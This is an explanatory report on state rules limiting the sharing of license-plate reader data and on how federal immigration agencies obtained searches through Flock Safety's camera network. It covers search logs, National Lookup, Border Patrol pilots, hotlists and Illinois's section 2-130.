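# State limits on sharing license-plate reader data and the immigration searches of Flock's network

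## Plate readers, Flock's shared network and the state rules at issue

An automated license plate reader, or plate reader, is a camera with software that photographs passing vehicles and records each plate with the time and place. Police in the United States use plate readers to find stolen cars, suspects and missing people. Several states limit which agencies may receive the data or what they may use it for, partly to keep it out of federal immigration enforcement. In 2025 and 2026, search records showed that officers had used the network of one company, Flock Safety, to search plate data for immigration purposes, including data from states with such limits.

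Plate readers are much older than Flock. The technology began in the United Kingdom in the mid-1970s as an aid to terrorism investigations, according to *What We Know*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center (Seets, 2026). It reached the United States in 1998, according to *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance* (Schwartz and Alajaji, 2026), which sets out the demands of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. For most of that time, police departments mainly searched data from their own cameras. The Texas Tribune (2026) explains that Flock's cameras differ from the older readers on police cruisers because they give distant agencies access to the data.

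### What a plate reader records

License-plate readers may be mounted on bridges, toll gantries or vehicles, Shelley, Finzen and Klaassen tell the Kansas legislature in *Automated License Plate Readers*. An algorithm finds the plate in the camera's image and converts the characters into text, which the system stores with the date, time and GPS location. Many systems also record the vehicle's type and color, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). With Flock's system, officers can look for a car without knowing its plate. The company's cameras log make, model, color and other identifying details, and officers can search those details in ordinary words, such as a car's color or a bumper sticker, Fortune (2026) reports.

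How much this reveals about a driver is disputed. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) argues that the company's cameras take still images at fixed locations, which is very different from keeping a continuous record of someone's movements. That fairly describes a single record, but Seets points out that networked cameras can reconstruct where a vehicle has been over days or weeks. How complete the reconstruction is depends on how many cameras an officer can search and how long the records are kept.

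Flock's standard retention period was 30 days until August 2026, when the company announced a cut to seven, with longer storage for evidence tied to a case number. Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported the change for the Associated Press in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*. Legal limits vary widely by state. Connecticut allows 21 days and Arkansas up to 150, according to *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)*, a guide from the privacy website State of Surveillance. In New Jersey, the records are kept for three years, The Indiana Citizen reported in May 2026.

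Police use the system for lookups and hotlists. In a lookup, an officer searches stored records, usually for one plate or a vehicle description, and gets the times and places at which cameras recorded the vehicle. A hotlist is a list of plates that police load into the system, which immediately compares each new plate with the list and alerts officers to a match (Maass, 2026, *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*). Short retention therefore greatly limits lookups but barely limits hotlists, because the match comes at the moment of capture.

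Each lookup creates a log entry that records who searched, when, which networks the search covered and the reason the officer typed in. Most of what the public knows about immigration searches comes from these logs. EFF obtained log entries through public records requests and analyzed them in *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters*. The entries cover more than 12 million searches that more than 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025.

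### Flock's business and its network

Flock, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, has "essentially dominated" license plate recognition in the United States, according to the industry analyst IPVM. Stanley (2026) quotes IPVM in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

Estimates of its size vary. Seets puts the number of Flock cameras above 100,000, using a map that volunteers maintain. The Congressional Research Service cites a crowdsourced count of more than 137,000 plate readers of all makes at the end of August 2026, with over 80 percent, or about 110,000, attributed to Flock. mitú's *Flock Cameras Are Everywhere Now, and People Are Fighting Back*, an August 2026 article, attributes to the company figures of around 120,000 cameras and roughly 7,000 law enforcement agencies in 49 states, all but Alaska.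 Other counts of agencies are lower. Michigan Public (2026) reported more than 5,000 in February, and GHSA's *Flock Safety*, the company's profile on the Governors Highway Safety Association website, lists 5,000 agencies, 6,000 communities and 1,000 businesses. These figures suggest well over 100,000 cameras and between 5,000 and 7,000 agencies. However, Rankin and Lauer cite an activist group's tracker that lists more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions that canceled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off their cameras in the first seven and a half months of 2026.

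A police department that signs with Flock generally buys a service, not cameras. In a contract with a Texas sheriff, Flock Safety (2022) counted the hardware and software as part of "Flock IP." The company's contract with San José, California, gives the city access to a service that runs on hardware Flock provides. That contract also covers footage from schools, homeowners' associations and businesses that use Flock, so a police search can reach well beyond police cameras.

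Neighboring towns with identical cameras may have different rights over what the cameras record, depending on their contracts and their state. Flock Safety states in a post about its terms that "Customers own and control their data," but its definition of that data has changed. An older agreement included footage in the agency's data, while the standard terms of December 2025 excluded raw footage from "Customer Data," according to HaveIBeenFlocked, a website run by critics of the company. Stanley found that by February 2026 the terms still gave customers formal ownership but let Flock alone decide how, when and in what form they could access their data. A promise that Flock would not sell customer data had also been removed. When Flock revised its terms again later in 2026, it noted that the online terms do not bind customers who signed a standalone agreement. Some provisions also vary by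 state. Braga (2026), in *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions*, shows this with Connecticut, where Flock cannot share plate data for immigration enforcement.

Who can search the data depends more on the sharing settings than on who formally owns it. As the ACLU describes, Flock pulls the readings from its customers' cameras into its own servers, where police search them. A department usually shares by changing a permission, without sending any data, and the other department's officers can then run lookups on its cameras. Under direct sharing, which the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (2025) calls "1:1 sharing," an agency opens its data to one other named agency. There are also statewide networks, and agencies that opted in to National Lookup could search each other's cameras across the country.

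Reciprocal sharing is a large part of the network's appeal. Cars cross city and state lines, and a small department with a handful of cameras can gain access to thousands of other networks by opening its own. Flock encourages agencies to share widely, according to EFF. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports Flock's own estimates that its cameras aided about a million police investigations in 2025 and helped find about 10,000 missing people. "Aided" could mean that the cameras contributed a good deal or very little.

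The drawback is that officers a department has never dealt with can search its data. EFF found that agencies commonly search thousands of networks even with no reason to think the vehicle has left the region. Police around the country had searched the plate data of Syracuse, New York, 4.4 million times, according to Stanley (2025), in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*. Stanley also recounts a reporter asking Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, whether the system could serve immigration purposes. Langley replied that if it was legal in a state, "we would not be in a position ..." and added that the company gives customers the tools to decide. Stanley objects that a town whose data is open to the whole country no longer has those tools, since anyone with access can pass the results to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

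The practice did not start with Flock. In 2019 the ACLU of Northern California described how ICE used a rival system, now run by Motorola, partly by asking friendly local officers to search it.

### Three kinds of state rule

A ban by recipient forbids giving plate data to certain bodies for any purpose. California lets a public agency share plate data only with another public agency, which the state's attorney general interprets to mean a California public agency. A ban by purpose forbids certain uses by anyone. Connecticut forbids using plate data for immigration enforcement. A non-cooperation law limits how far local police may help federal immigration enforcement, whether or not plate readers are involved. The Keep Washington Working Act of 2019 generally bars the state's local police from giving immigration authorities nonpublic personal information in noncriminal matters.

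A sheriff's deputy in another state might look up a plate as a favor to ICE, in a search that covers cameras in a state with one of these rules. If the rule bans sharing based on who receives the data, the deputy should never have had access, and anyone can check this against the list of agencies with permission to search. If it bans sharing based on purpose, the same deputy may be allowed to search for a stolen car an hour later, and only the reason the deputy typed distinguishes the two lookups in the log. Under a non-cooperation law, the first question is whether a police department that opened its cameras to the deputy months ago has "helped" ICE at all.

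Flock builds some of these rules into its software. Flock Safety's *Flock Aligns License Plate Reader Technology with State-Specific Legal Frameworks*, published in February 2026, lists eight states where the company filters out searches that indicate an immigration purpose: California, Colorado, Illinois, New Jersey, Oregon, Vermont, Virginia and Washington. Connecticut was not yet on the list because its law came in May.

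Most state plate-reader laws deal with matters other than data sharing, such as retention periods and written policies, and many states have no such law. At least 28 states have a statute that deals expressly with plate readers, according to the latest National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) table, updated on September 28, 2026, which State of Surveillance reports and checks. The count includes some laws that are narrow or not specific to plate readers. Indiana's only listed law covers homeowners' associations, Kansas only exempts plate data from open-records requests, and Colorado's rule concerns government camera footage generally. NCSL lists nothing for New York, Texas, Pennsylvania, Ohio or Massachusetts, among others.

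The number has nonetheless grown quickly. NCSL counted 16 states in February 2022, according to a State of Oregon document. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association (2025), which also counts administrative rules, found 23 in September 2025. Washington, Oregon, Connecticut, New Mexico, Kentucky and New Jersey all passed new laws in 2026. Congress has passed no law specific to police use of plate readers, so where a state has no rules, the limits come from city councils, department policy, contracts and the Constitution.

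### Chronology, May 2025 to late 2026

- May 2025: The news site 404 Media reported that local officers were running national lookups on behalf of ICE.
- June 2025: Evanston, Illinois, revoked out-of-state access to its plate data after records showed at least seven searches for ICE.
- June 2025: Austin, Texas, decided not to renew its Flock contract.
- July 2025: Virginia's limits on sharing plate data took effect.
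- August 2025: An audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had let Customs and Border Protection (CBP) reach Illinois cameras, as My Privacy Blog recounts.
- October 2025: California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for sharing plate data with out-of-state police.
- October 2025: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to restrict the use of plate data, a decision covered in WTOP's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025).
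- October 21, 2025: The University of Washington Center for Human Rights reported that Border Patrol, a part of CBP, had access to local plate data in Washington, some of it without the agencies' explicit authorization.
- February 2026: Denver cut off Flock and turned to a competitor, Axon, Axios reported.
- March 2026: Washington enacted Senate Bill 6002, its first plate-reader law, summarized in Ban the Cams' *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026).
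- March 31, 2026: Oregon's governor signed Senate Bill 1516, which took effect at once, according to Nanguneri (2026), in *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*.
- May 4, 2026: Connecticut approved Public Act 26-14, with plate-reader limits to start on October 1.
- June 25, 2026: Maass, writing for EFF, drew attention to hotlists as a way for local police to scan for immigrants.
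- July 2026: Republicans in Congress filed at least two bills to restrict plate readers.
- August 13, 2026: Flock announced shorter retention, mandatory case numbers and a setting to block outside searches by type of offense, with its new safeguards due to become mandatory by January 1.
- September 2026: Missouri's governor, Mike Kehoe, ordered safeguards for state-funded agencies that use plate readers, as reported by Nozicka and Davis (2026), in *There is little state regulation of Flock cameras in Iowa*.
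- September 2026: A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on plate readers, at which the ACLU called for a ban.
- October 2026: A federal judge in Oklahoma became the first in the country to rule that a Flock search had violated the Fourth Amendment, according to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026).

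## How immigration agencies got at local plate data

ICE had no contract with Flock when the first search records came out in May 2025, but its agents got plate data, mainly by asking local police to look it up. Border Patrol also had its own access to Flock for about three and a half months in 2025 and used it to search cameras whose owners had not knowingly agreed to this.

Flock gives each customer two search logs every month, as the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) explains in *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). One lists searches by the customer's own officers, and the other lists searches of the customer's cameras by outsiders. Neither log records what a search found, so the logs can show that an immigration search included a town's cameras but not whether those cameras helped ICE find anyone.

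### Local officers who search for federal agents

A federal agent calls or emails a local officer, who types the plate and a reason into Flock and passes on the times and places the search returns. The agent needs no account, and nobody has to change a setting, because the officer uses the department's existing access.

In the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026), a Florida state trooper described getting calls from ICE agents who were planning an arrest. If the agents could show a warrant for the person's arrest or deportation, the trooper would check where and when that person usually drove. Agents have also made requests by email. In June 2025, agents from Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a division of ICE, and from other agencies emailed police mailing lists to ask for Flock searches. Officers in several western Washington jurisdictions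 ran them, according to the blog DivestSPD, which UWCHR cites.

The log records which officer and department ran the search. It shows the federal agent's involvement only if the officer mentions it in the reason field. The practice became known because enough officers mentioned it.

The first large body of evidence appeared in *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* (Koebler, 2025), a 404 Media story. Researchers had used a public records request to get a search log from the police department in Danville, Illinois. Police across the country could search Danville's cameras, so the log recorded their searches too. It covered June 1, 2024 to May 5, 2025 and held millions of entries. The researchers found more than 4,000 with immigration-related words in the reason field.

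Officers typed "immigration," "ICE," "ICE WARRANT" and "ICE+ERO" as reasons for their searches. ERO stands for Enforcement and Removal Operations, the part of ICE that handles deportations. On March 6, 2025, Dallas police ran a series of "ICE+ERO" searches across 6,674 camera networks with 77,771 devices. Officers mentioned ICE in searches under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but every search with "immigration" as the reason came after Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

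Police may have run some of the 4,000 searches for reasons other than immigration enforcement. When Koebler asked the departments, several gave other explanations. Police in Evanston, Illinois, had been helping HSI catch a suspect in a nationwide retail theft ring. The Missouri State Highway Patrol had entered "immigration" after a traffic stop with signs of human trafficking. In Palos Heights, Illinois, the police chief did not know why an officer on a federal drug task force had entered "immigration violation," and suggested the entry might be poorly worded.

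The number could also be far too low. Danville's log includes only searches that covered its cameras, and a keyword filter misses any search that an officer ran on ICE's behalf but described only as "investigation."

The entries that mention HSI are the hardest to classify. HSI traditionally investigates crimes such as child abuse and human trafficking, so helping it need not involve immigration enforcement. That argument had become much weaker by late 2025. *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network* (Cox, 2025) cites internal ICE data, published by the Cato Institute, showing that 6,198 HSI agents, nearly 90 percent, were working on deportation operations. The data don't establish the purpose of any particular search, but a local officer could no longer assume that a request from HSI concerned an ordinary criminal case.

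Other logs contain clearer cases. On May 23, 2025, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office in Washington ran two searches across 89 networks, giving "ICE" as the reason. UWCHR found matching entries in the logs of at least ten other agencies in the state and concluded that the searches "almost certainly" broke the Keep Washington Working Act. In New York, police ran searches on behalf of ICE for drivers not suspected of a crime, giving reasons such as "Immigration (civil/administrative)," according to the privacy group S.T.O.P. and the civil rights organization LatinoJustice PRLDEF.

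In some places this work is official policy. ICE says it has cooperation agreements with state and local police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions. Some of these fall under the 287(g) program, which lets ICE delegate immigration enforcement to local officers. Florida has expanded the program widely, and its wildlife police ran 38 "immigration" searches across thousands of networks in January 2026, according to Ban the Cams' *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* (2026).

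Some local officers gave federal agents their logins. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wrote to the Federal Trade Commission that a Drug Enforcement Administration officer had run several searches from the account of a Palos Heights detective, who confirmed that such sharing was common. In Colorado, Loveland police admitted giving the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) access to their account for ICE-related searches, according to Boulder Reporting Lab (2025), a local news site.

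Shared logins make the log wrong about who ran a search. Loveland police could search Denver's cameras, so a federal agent using a Loveland login could too, The Colorado Sun reported. Denver would have seen only a search by Loveland police. Denver cut off Loveland's access after the story came out.

### Out-of-state police and National Lookup

National Lookup often lets an officer who helps ICE search far beyond the local cameras. An administrator opts the department in by ticking one box, and from then on the department does not approve agencies or searches individually.

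By default, only a department's own officers can search its Flock cameras. Most departments change this setting because Flock lets an agency search nationally only if it opens its own cameras to national searches. Flock told Wyden (2025) that 75 percent of its law enforcement customers had enrolled in national search by August 2025.

A department can discover outsiders' immigration searches by reading its log, but having a log doesn't guarantee that it will. When Koebler asked Danville about the searches, the police chief replied that the data did not show Danville's own officers acting for ICE. Koebler had asked about officers from other agencies, and the chief did not answer the follow-up. The mayor said that "what is being alleged is not happening."

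In February 2025 the police chief of Boulder, Colorado, told city councilmembers that the department used Flock only for legitimate investigations and that city policy forbade using the data for immigration enforcement. But Boulder had been sharing its data nationally for more than three years. Boulder Reporting Lab found that local and outside searches included the city's cameras 5,438 times on January 1, 2025 alone. A police spokesperson later conceded that the department "could not then, and cannot now, speak for any other agency," and said it kept no list of the agencies that had used its data. In June 2025 Boulder limited sharing to about 90 Colorado agencies.

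Colorado Newsline's *Frequent immigration-related searches of Denver Flock camera data revealed in logs* reports more than 1,400 immigration-related searches of data from the city's 111 cameras between June 2024 and April 2025. Most of the searchers from outside Denver were police from other states. Denver left National Lookup on April 8, 2025, after opposition from the city council.

These counts should not be added together, because a nationwide search appears in the log of every department it covers. Many of Denver's 1,400 searches are probably also among Danville's 4,000.

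In Washington, UWCHR found searches with reasons such as "ICE," "ERO" and "criminal alien" in 19 agencies' logs for January through August 2025. Of the agencies it examined, only three had neither these searches nor any by Border Patrol in their logs: the Kittitas County Sheriff's Office and the police in Mount Vernon and Olympia. These three appeared to share only with agencies in Washington, which suggests that a simple in-state limit works fairly well, but the evidence is thin. UWCHR had only one month of logs from Kittitas County, and its table records out-of-state organizations on that county's sharing list.

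A department may struggle to work out how exposed its own data is. Renton's sharing report listed 91 organizations that had opened their cameras to the city's police, yet Renton officers had run searches across as many as 6,511 networks. National Lookup would explain the difference, but the records did not show whether Renton had turned it on. They also included the number of networks in each search but not the networks' names.

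### Direct sharing with Border Patrol

With direct sharing, a federal agency doesn't need a local officer's help. Border Patrol, which had its own Flock account, sent a request to a local department. If the department accepted, Border Patrol agents could search its cameras themselves. The department's sharing report would list Border Patrol, and its log would show searches by "US Border Patrol [Federal]." Since someone at the department has to accept the request, the department ought to know that Border Patrol has access.

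UWCHR's study is the best evidence of how common this was, at least in one state. Starting in July 2025, its researchers sent records requests to 48 Washington agencies that used Flock, asking for both kinds of log and the sharing settings. They had reviewed records from 35 when they published in October. At least eight had given Border Patrol access to their cameras at some point that year: the Benton County Sheriff's Office and the police in Arlington, Auburn, Lakewood, Richland, Sunnyside, Wenatchee and Yakima.

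The researchers did not draw a random sample, and several agencies withheld logs, so eight is a minimum for the state and does not support a national estimate.

Some police departments may never have checked who was searching their camera data. Several public records officers told UWCHR that nobody had asked for these reports before, and seemed not to know how to get them. Sedro-Woolley replied that it had no logs to release because it had never run the reports. Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused to release the logs of outside searches, arguing that the logs were not public records because their agencies had not reviewed them.

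Even a careful administrator could have missed that data was being shared with immigration agencies. A detailed report from Yakima dates the city's sharing with Border Patrol and HSI to 6:03 p.m. on May 19, 2025, but a shorter report from the same day lists neither agency.

### Searches that departments had not authorized

Border Patrol's searches also appeared in the logs of at least ten Washington police departments that had not explicitly given it access, including Renton, Prosser, Ellensburg and Mukilteo. Including departments that had agreed to share, UWCHR found that Border Patrol searched the data of at least 17 agencies between May 9 and August 24, 2025. Dozens of Border Patrol users ran the searches. Some gave reasons that suggested a criminal case, such as "narcotics trafficking," while others typed "immigration" or just "targeting."

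National Lookup is the most likely explanation for Border Patrol's access. UWCHR could not confirm this because the records did not show which departments had joined. But Wyden, whose staff questioned Flock, said the company had let CBP use the national search tool. A department that joined National Lookup to trade data with other police would therefore also have opened its cameras to Border Patrol, without receiving a request.

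Boulder fits this account. The city had National Lookup turned on until June 2025, and by then Border Patrol had run more than 100 searches that covered Boulder's cameras. According to the city's website, the police have no agreement that lets Border Patrol run Flock searches. That can be true, because Border Patrol did not need an agreement with Boulder under National Lookup.

CBP's searches reached most of Flock's network. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* used data from three police departments to show that CBP regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras. One of the departments said it had not known or understood that it was sharing data with CBP. A summary of the story, *CBP quietly used Flock's camera system for nationwide vehicle tracking*, adds that CBP's searches on June 13 covered 6,429 networks, while other agencies' searches covered 6,049.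 The extra networks might belong to departments that shared data directly with Border Patrol.

The number of searches is less certain. Flock told Wyden that CBP had run about 200 during the pilot, but UWCHR found thousands in Washington's logs. Much of that gap could be double counting, since 200 searches that each covered 17 agencies would leave 3,400 log entries. Boulder's figure is harder to reconcile with Flock's. Border Patrol had searched Boulder's cameras more than 100 times by sometime in June, and UWCHR found that the searches peaked in July and August. If both are right, the total was probably well over 200, unless Flock counts searches differently from how its logs record them.

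A case in California suggests that some departments may never have opted in to nationwide searching. Police in Mountain View audited their system and found that Flock had turned on the feature without their permission, according to Ban the Cams' *Mountain View officials allege federal, state agencies accessed Flock camera data* (2026). The agencies that gained access included ATF, Air Force bases and the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which manages federal property. None of these is an immigration agency. Mountain View police publicly criticized Flock, as Techdirt's *Cops Criticize Flock Safety After It's Caught Handing Out Access* (2026) describes.

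Mountain View's account contradicts Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?*, which says the company "has no ability to override" an agency's decision not to work with a federal body.

### Flock's federal pilot programs

Border Patrol's access came from a pilot program that Flock had not disclosed and at first denied. The company had assured police customers that it did not give the Department of Homeland Security access to its system. In June 2025, when critics objected to the searches for ICE, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote that sharing was "a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." The CBP pilot had been running since May 9, according to company dates quoted by Have I Been Flocked.

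In August, 9NEWS's *Loveland Police sharing access to license plate reader data with Border Patrol* revealed that the Colorado city had given Border Patrol access to its license-plate reader data. Flock replied that Border Patrol was not a customer, was not on the national network and had only a one-to-one arrangement with Loveland. Later that month, the company admitted to the pilot, after what Ban the Cams' *Flock admits federal immigration agents have direct access to tracking data* (2025) calls months of public denials.

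On August 25, Langley (2025) conceded in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that some of Flock's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information." Langley wrote that Flock had run limited pilots with CBP and HSI to help them fight human trafficking and fentanyl distribution, and had paused all federal pilots the week before. Also on August 25, the Illinois Secretary of State announced that an audit had found that CBP had accessed Illinois data, according to an Associated Press report published by Denver7, *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies among investigation concerns*.

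Langley attributed the problem to both communication and software. Flock had not created "distinct permissions and protocols" for federal users, so the system treated Border Patrol much like a police department in the next county. The software failure seems to have been more serious, because even a local administrator who knew about the pilot would have had no separate setting to exclude federal agencies while sharing with everyone else. Langley promised to put federal users in their own labeled category and to stop adding them to statewide or national lookups.

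The August statement was also incomplete. In September Flock told Wyden's staff that the Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) had also taken part in the pilot, and that HSI had run about 175 searches. NCIS confirmed to Cox that it had evaluated Flock and no longer had access. The Secret Service declined to comment.

Flock blamed "internal miscommunication" for telling customers that it had no relationship with Homeland Security. Wyden rejected this explanation and wrote that the company had "deceived" customers. The explanation could be true, since the people who write public statements may not know about a sales trial. But it is harder to believe because Flock later described the Loveland access as someone else's arrangement, after reporters had found it.

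The pause closed the federal accounts, but it did not stop local officers from searching on ICE's behalf. Michael Soyfer, a lawyer suing over Flock cameras, predicted in the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025) that "in reality it will do very little."

### Federal access since the pause

Immigration agencies do not appear to have regained their own accounts. According to Michigan Public, Flock told NPR in early 2026 that the CBP and HSI pilots had ended. The Washington Examiner found that neither ICE nor CBP had a contract as of August. In November, a Flock spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company was the only major plate-reader provider without a Homeland Security contract (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*).

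One source, STPP's *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (a June 2026 paper from a public policy program at the University of Michigan), states that ICE "recently contracted with Flock Safety," but that looks like a mistake in light of the later reports.

According to Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026), the company's customers include other federal bodies, such as national parks, Veterans Affairs hospitals and military bases. These can set up direct sharing with local police where the law allows and the local agency agrees. Flock has also publicly argued for closer work with federal law enforcement. Its *Fewer Victims, Stronger Safeguards* describes a system in which federal users cannot find a local agency until that agency chooses to be visible to them. The federal agency must then request access, and the local agency must accept.

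This is an improvement on the pilots, in which a department could end up sharing with Border Patrol because it had agreed to share with someone else. It still relies on Flock's settings working as the company describes, and Mountain View disputes that they do.

Flock has meanwhile narrowed its denial. In an archived copy of its January 2026 page, the company said it did not work with ICE "or any other sub-agency of the Department of Homeland Security." The newer version of that sentence mentions only ICE. The change does not prove that Flock works with CBP or HSI, and the November statement suggests it does not, but the new wording leaves the company more room to work with them in future.

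Asking local police is still the obvious way for ICE to get plate data. A former senior ICE official told the Washington Examiner that such cooperation began before Trump returned to office and grew as more departments signed up with both Flock and ICE. In late October 2026, about three dozen lawmakers wrote to ICE's acting director to object to a surveillance system "operating out of sight," Wilkins reports.

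### Hotlists with immigration entries

Local police can also look for immigrants on ICE's behalf without anyone running a search. Many departments use hotlists from the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI database. The lists cover topics such as "Stolen Vehicle," "Missing Person," and "Immigration Violator." EFF found in the NCIC operating manual that only ICE can add records to the "Immigration Violator" list.

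The file covers people deported for drug trafficking, firearms trafficking or serious violent crimes, as well as foreign-born people who have violated immigration law. It includes plates tied to administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge. ICE can add a plate if it has reasonable grounds to think the person may be driving that vehicle.

If an administrator selects "Immigration Violator" from a drop-down menu of topics in Flock's settings, the local department gets an alert when a plate matches one of ICE's entries. Flock told EFF that ICE gets no alert. The local police can call ICE, stop the car or do nothing.

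The department that owns the cameras can see whether it has selected the topic, but outsiders usually can't, because many departments disclose that they use NCIC hotlists without naming the topics. The search logs that exposed the other routes are also of little use here, because no officer types in a plate or a reason.

EFF instead asked departments around the country for their hotlist settings. Thirteen had replied by the time it published its findings in June 2026. Some had turned on the immigration list, while others used NCIC hotlists with that list turned off. Abington, Massachusetts, and Akron, Ohio, refused to release the information. Thirteen replies are enough to show that departments in several places use the immigration list, but not how common this is.

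Police in Sparks, Nevada, prohibit the use of their plate readers for immigration enforcement, yet EFF's records show that they use ICE's hotlist. EFF argues that this is immigration enforcement. A department could fairly defend using the list to find people with serious criminal records, but that defense does not cover entries that rest only on an administrative warrant. An alert does not oblige police to call ICE, but a department has little reason to subscribe to alerts from a list that only ICE can fill unless someone intends to act on them.

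## Illinois: a ban by purpose, a written declaration and the Secretary of State's audits

Illinois forbids sharing plate data for immigration enforcement, and out-of-state police must promise in writing to respect that limit before they receive any data. In 2025 the Secretary of State's office found that police in other states had run hundreds of immigration-related searches of data from one suburb's cameras, and that U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had also accessed Illinois data. The law fairly clearly covers the out-of-state police, but it is much less certain whether it covers CBP.

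### What section 2-130 requires

The rule is section 2-130 of the Illinois Vehicle Code, which took effect on January 1, 2024. Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias, whose office handles state policy on plate readers, championed it. Rep. Ann Williams, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, explained its purpose in *Rep. Williams’ Bill Protecting ALPR Data Privacy signed into Law*. It was mainly meant to protect the privacy of the growing number of people who come to Illinois for reproductive health care, but the law also covers immigration.

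The Illinois General Assembly's *User of automated license plate readers; prohibitions* binds every "ALPR user," meaning a person or entity that "owns or operates" a plate reader. This includes police departments, as well as shops and homeowners' associations if police receive data from their cameras. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2023) noted this breadth while the bill was before the legislature.

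Flock is probably an ALPR user too, because the definition depends on who owns or operates the camera, not on who owns the data, and Flock generally keeps the cameras and sells its customers a service. This weakens one of the company's main defenses. Flock representative Holly Beilin told Illinois Times that police agencies own the data and are responsible if they share it improperly.

Subsection (b) contains the ban. An ALPR user may not sell, share, transfer or "allow access to" plate information to "any state or local jurisdiction" for the purpose of investigating or enforcing two kinds of law:

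- laws that interfere with reproductive care or other health care that Illinois protects
- laws that permit the detention or investigation of a person based on immigration status

The words "allow access to" are important because Flock's customers can share data without sending anyone a file.

Illinois's ban depends on the purpose of the search, so police in Missouri can still search Illinois cameras for a stolen car. The Daily Illini (2025) also lists felonies, carjackings and missing-person alerts among the permitted uses.

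Under subsection (c), an ALPR user must obtain a written declaration from an out-of-state law enforcement agency before sharing data with it, even in a murder case. In the declaration, the agency promises not to use the data in a way that violates the ban. The section does not require anyone to check afterwards whether the agency kept that promise.

The remaining subsections require users to keep plate information as confidential as the law permits, and they preserve rights under the state's Reproductive Health Act. The section sets no fine or criminal penalty, gives drivers no right to sue and does not mention audits. For its audits, the Secretary's office relies on its general authority to administer the Vehicle Code, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

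### A Texas sheriff searches Mount Prospect

On May 9, 2025, the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, used National Lookup to search for a woman who had recently had an abortion. The search covered more than 83,000 cameras, including those of Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb. The village had no data-sharing agreement with the sheriff, and its cameras had never recorded the plate, according to the Village of Mount Prospect's *Flock LPR Cameras*.

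Whether this search fell under the ban depends on why the sheriff's office ran it. Flock Safety (2025) relayed the sheriff's account that relatives had reported the woman had given herself an abortion and run away, and feared she was hurt. She was found safe in Dallas a couple of days later. Flock also said she was never under criminal investigation. If this is accurate, the search was for a missing person, which the ban allows.

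The Secretary's office disagreed. Walczyk, in *Giannoulias Cracks Down on Unlawful Use of License Plate Reader Data*, cited reports that Texas police had illegally accessed the data to track down the woman over an "abortion care-related matter." Records published in October 2025 also conflict with the sheriff's account. The ban applied if deputies were investigating a possible abortion offense. They could also have been worried about the woman's safety, and the section has no rule for a search with two purposes.

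The declaration requirement is easier to apply, because the sheriff needed a written declaration whatever the reason for the search. Mount Prospect thought it had a system for meeting this requirement. In March 2024 a member of Lucy Parsons Labs, a transparency group, asked the village for every declaration it had received. The exchange is in MuckRock's *ALPR Declarations 2024 (Mount Prospect Police Department)* (2024). The police replied that every agency outside Illinois had to acknowledge and agree to a notice before the department would share data. They attached the notice and a list of the agencies they shared data with, but did not mention any signed declarations.

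National Lookup bypassed that system. Mount Prospect had opted in without knowing that this opened its cameras to agencies with which it had no agreement, according to the village's *Police Department Response to Flock License Plate Reader Investigation* (2025). Its police chief, Michael Eterno, later said the department had "inadvertently clicked on" the feature, as quoted in the Daily Herald's *Mount Prospect renews contract with controversial license plate camera reader outfit*.

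Adams (2025), in *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says*, likewise reported that Mount Prospect's settings gave other agencies access without written attestations. But Flock wrote that agencies had run impermissible searches "despite affirming compliance with Illinois law" within its system.

Both could be right if Flock collected electronic promises that Mount Prospect never saw. It is unclear whether such a promise satisfies subsection (c), which requires the ALPR user to obtain the declaration. Flock could argue that it is itself an ALPR user and obtained the promises directly, but then it would have to accept that the ban applies to Flock.

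Mount Prospect also pointed out that none of its data went to Texas, since its cameras had never recorded the plate. This argument helps little under the ban, which forbids allowing access to data as well as handing it over. It is slightly stronger under the declaration, because subsection (c) uses only the word "share," and arguably no data is shared when a search finds nothing. The deputy still learned that the car had not passed those cameras, and would have received any sighting automatically.

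Secretary of State Giannoulias told reporters it was "almost irrelevant" whether other agencies broke the law "maliciously or unintentionally." Trisha Chokshi, an immigration attorney in Mount Prospect, disagreed in Shaw Local's *Secretary of State*, saying it would matter whether someone had shared the data willfully or inadvertently.

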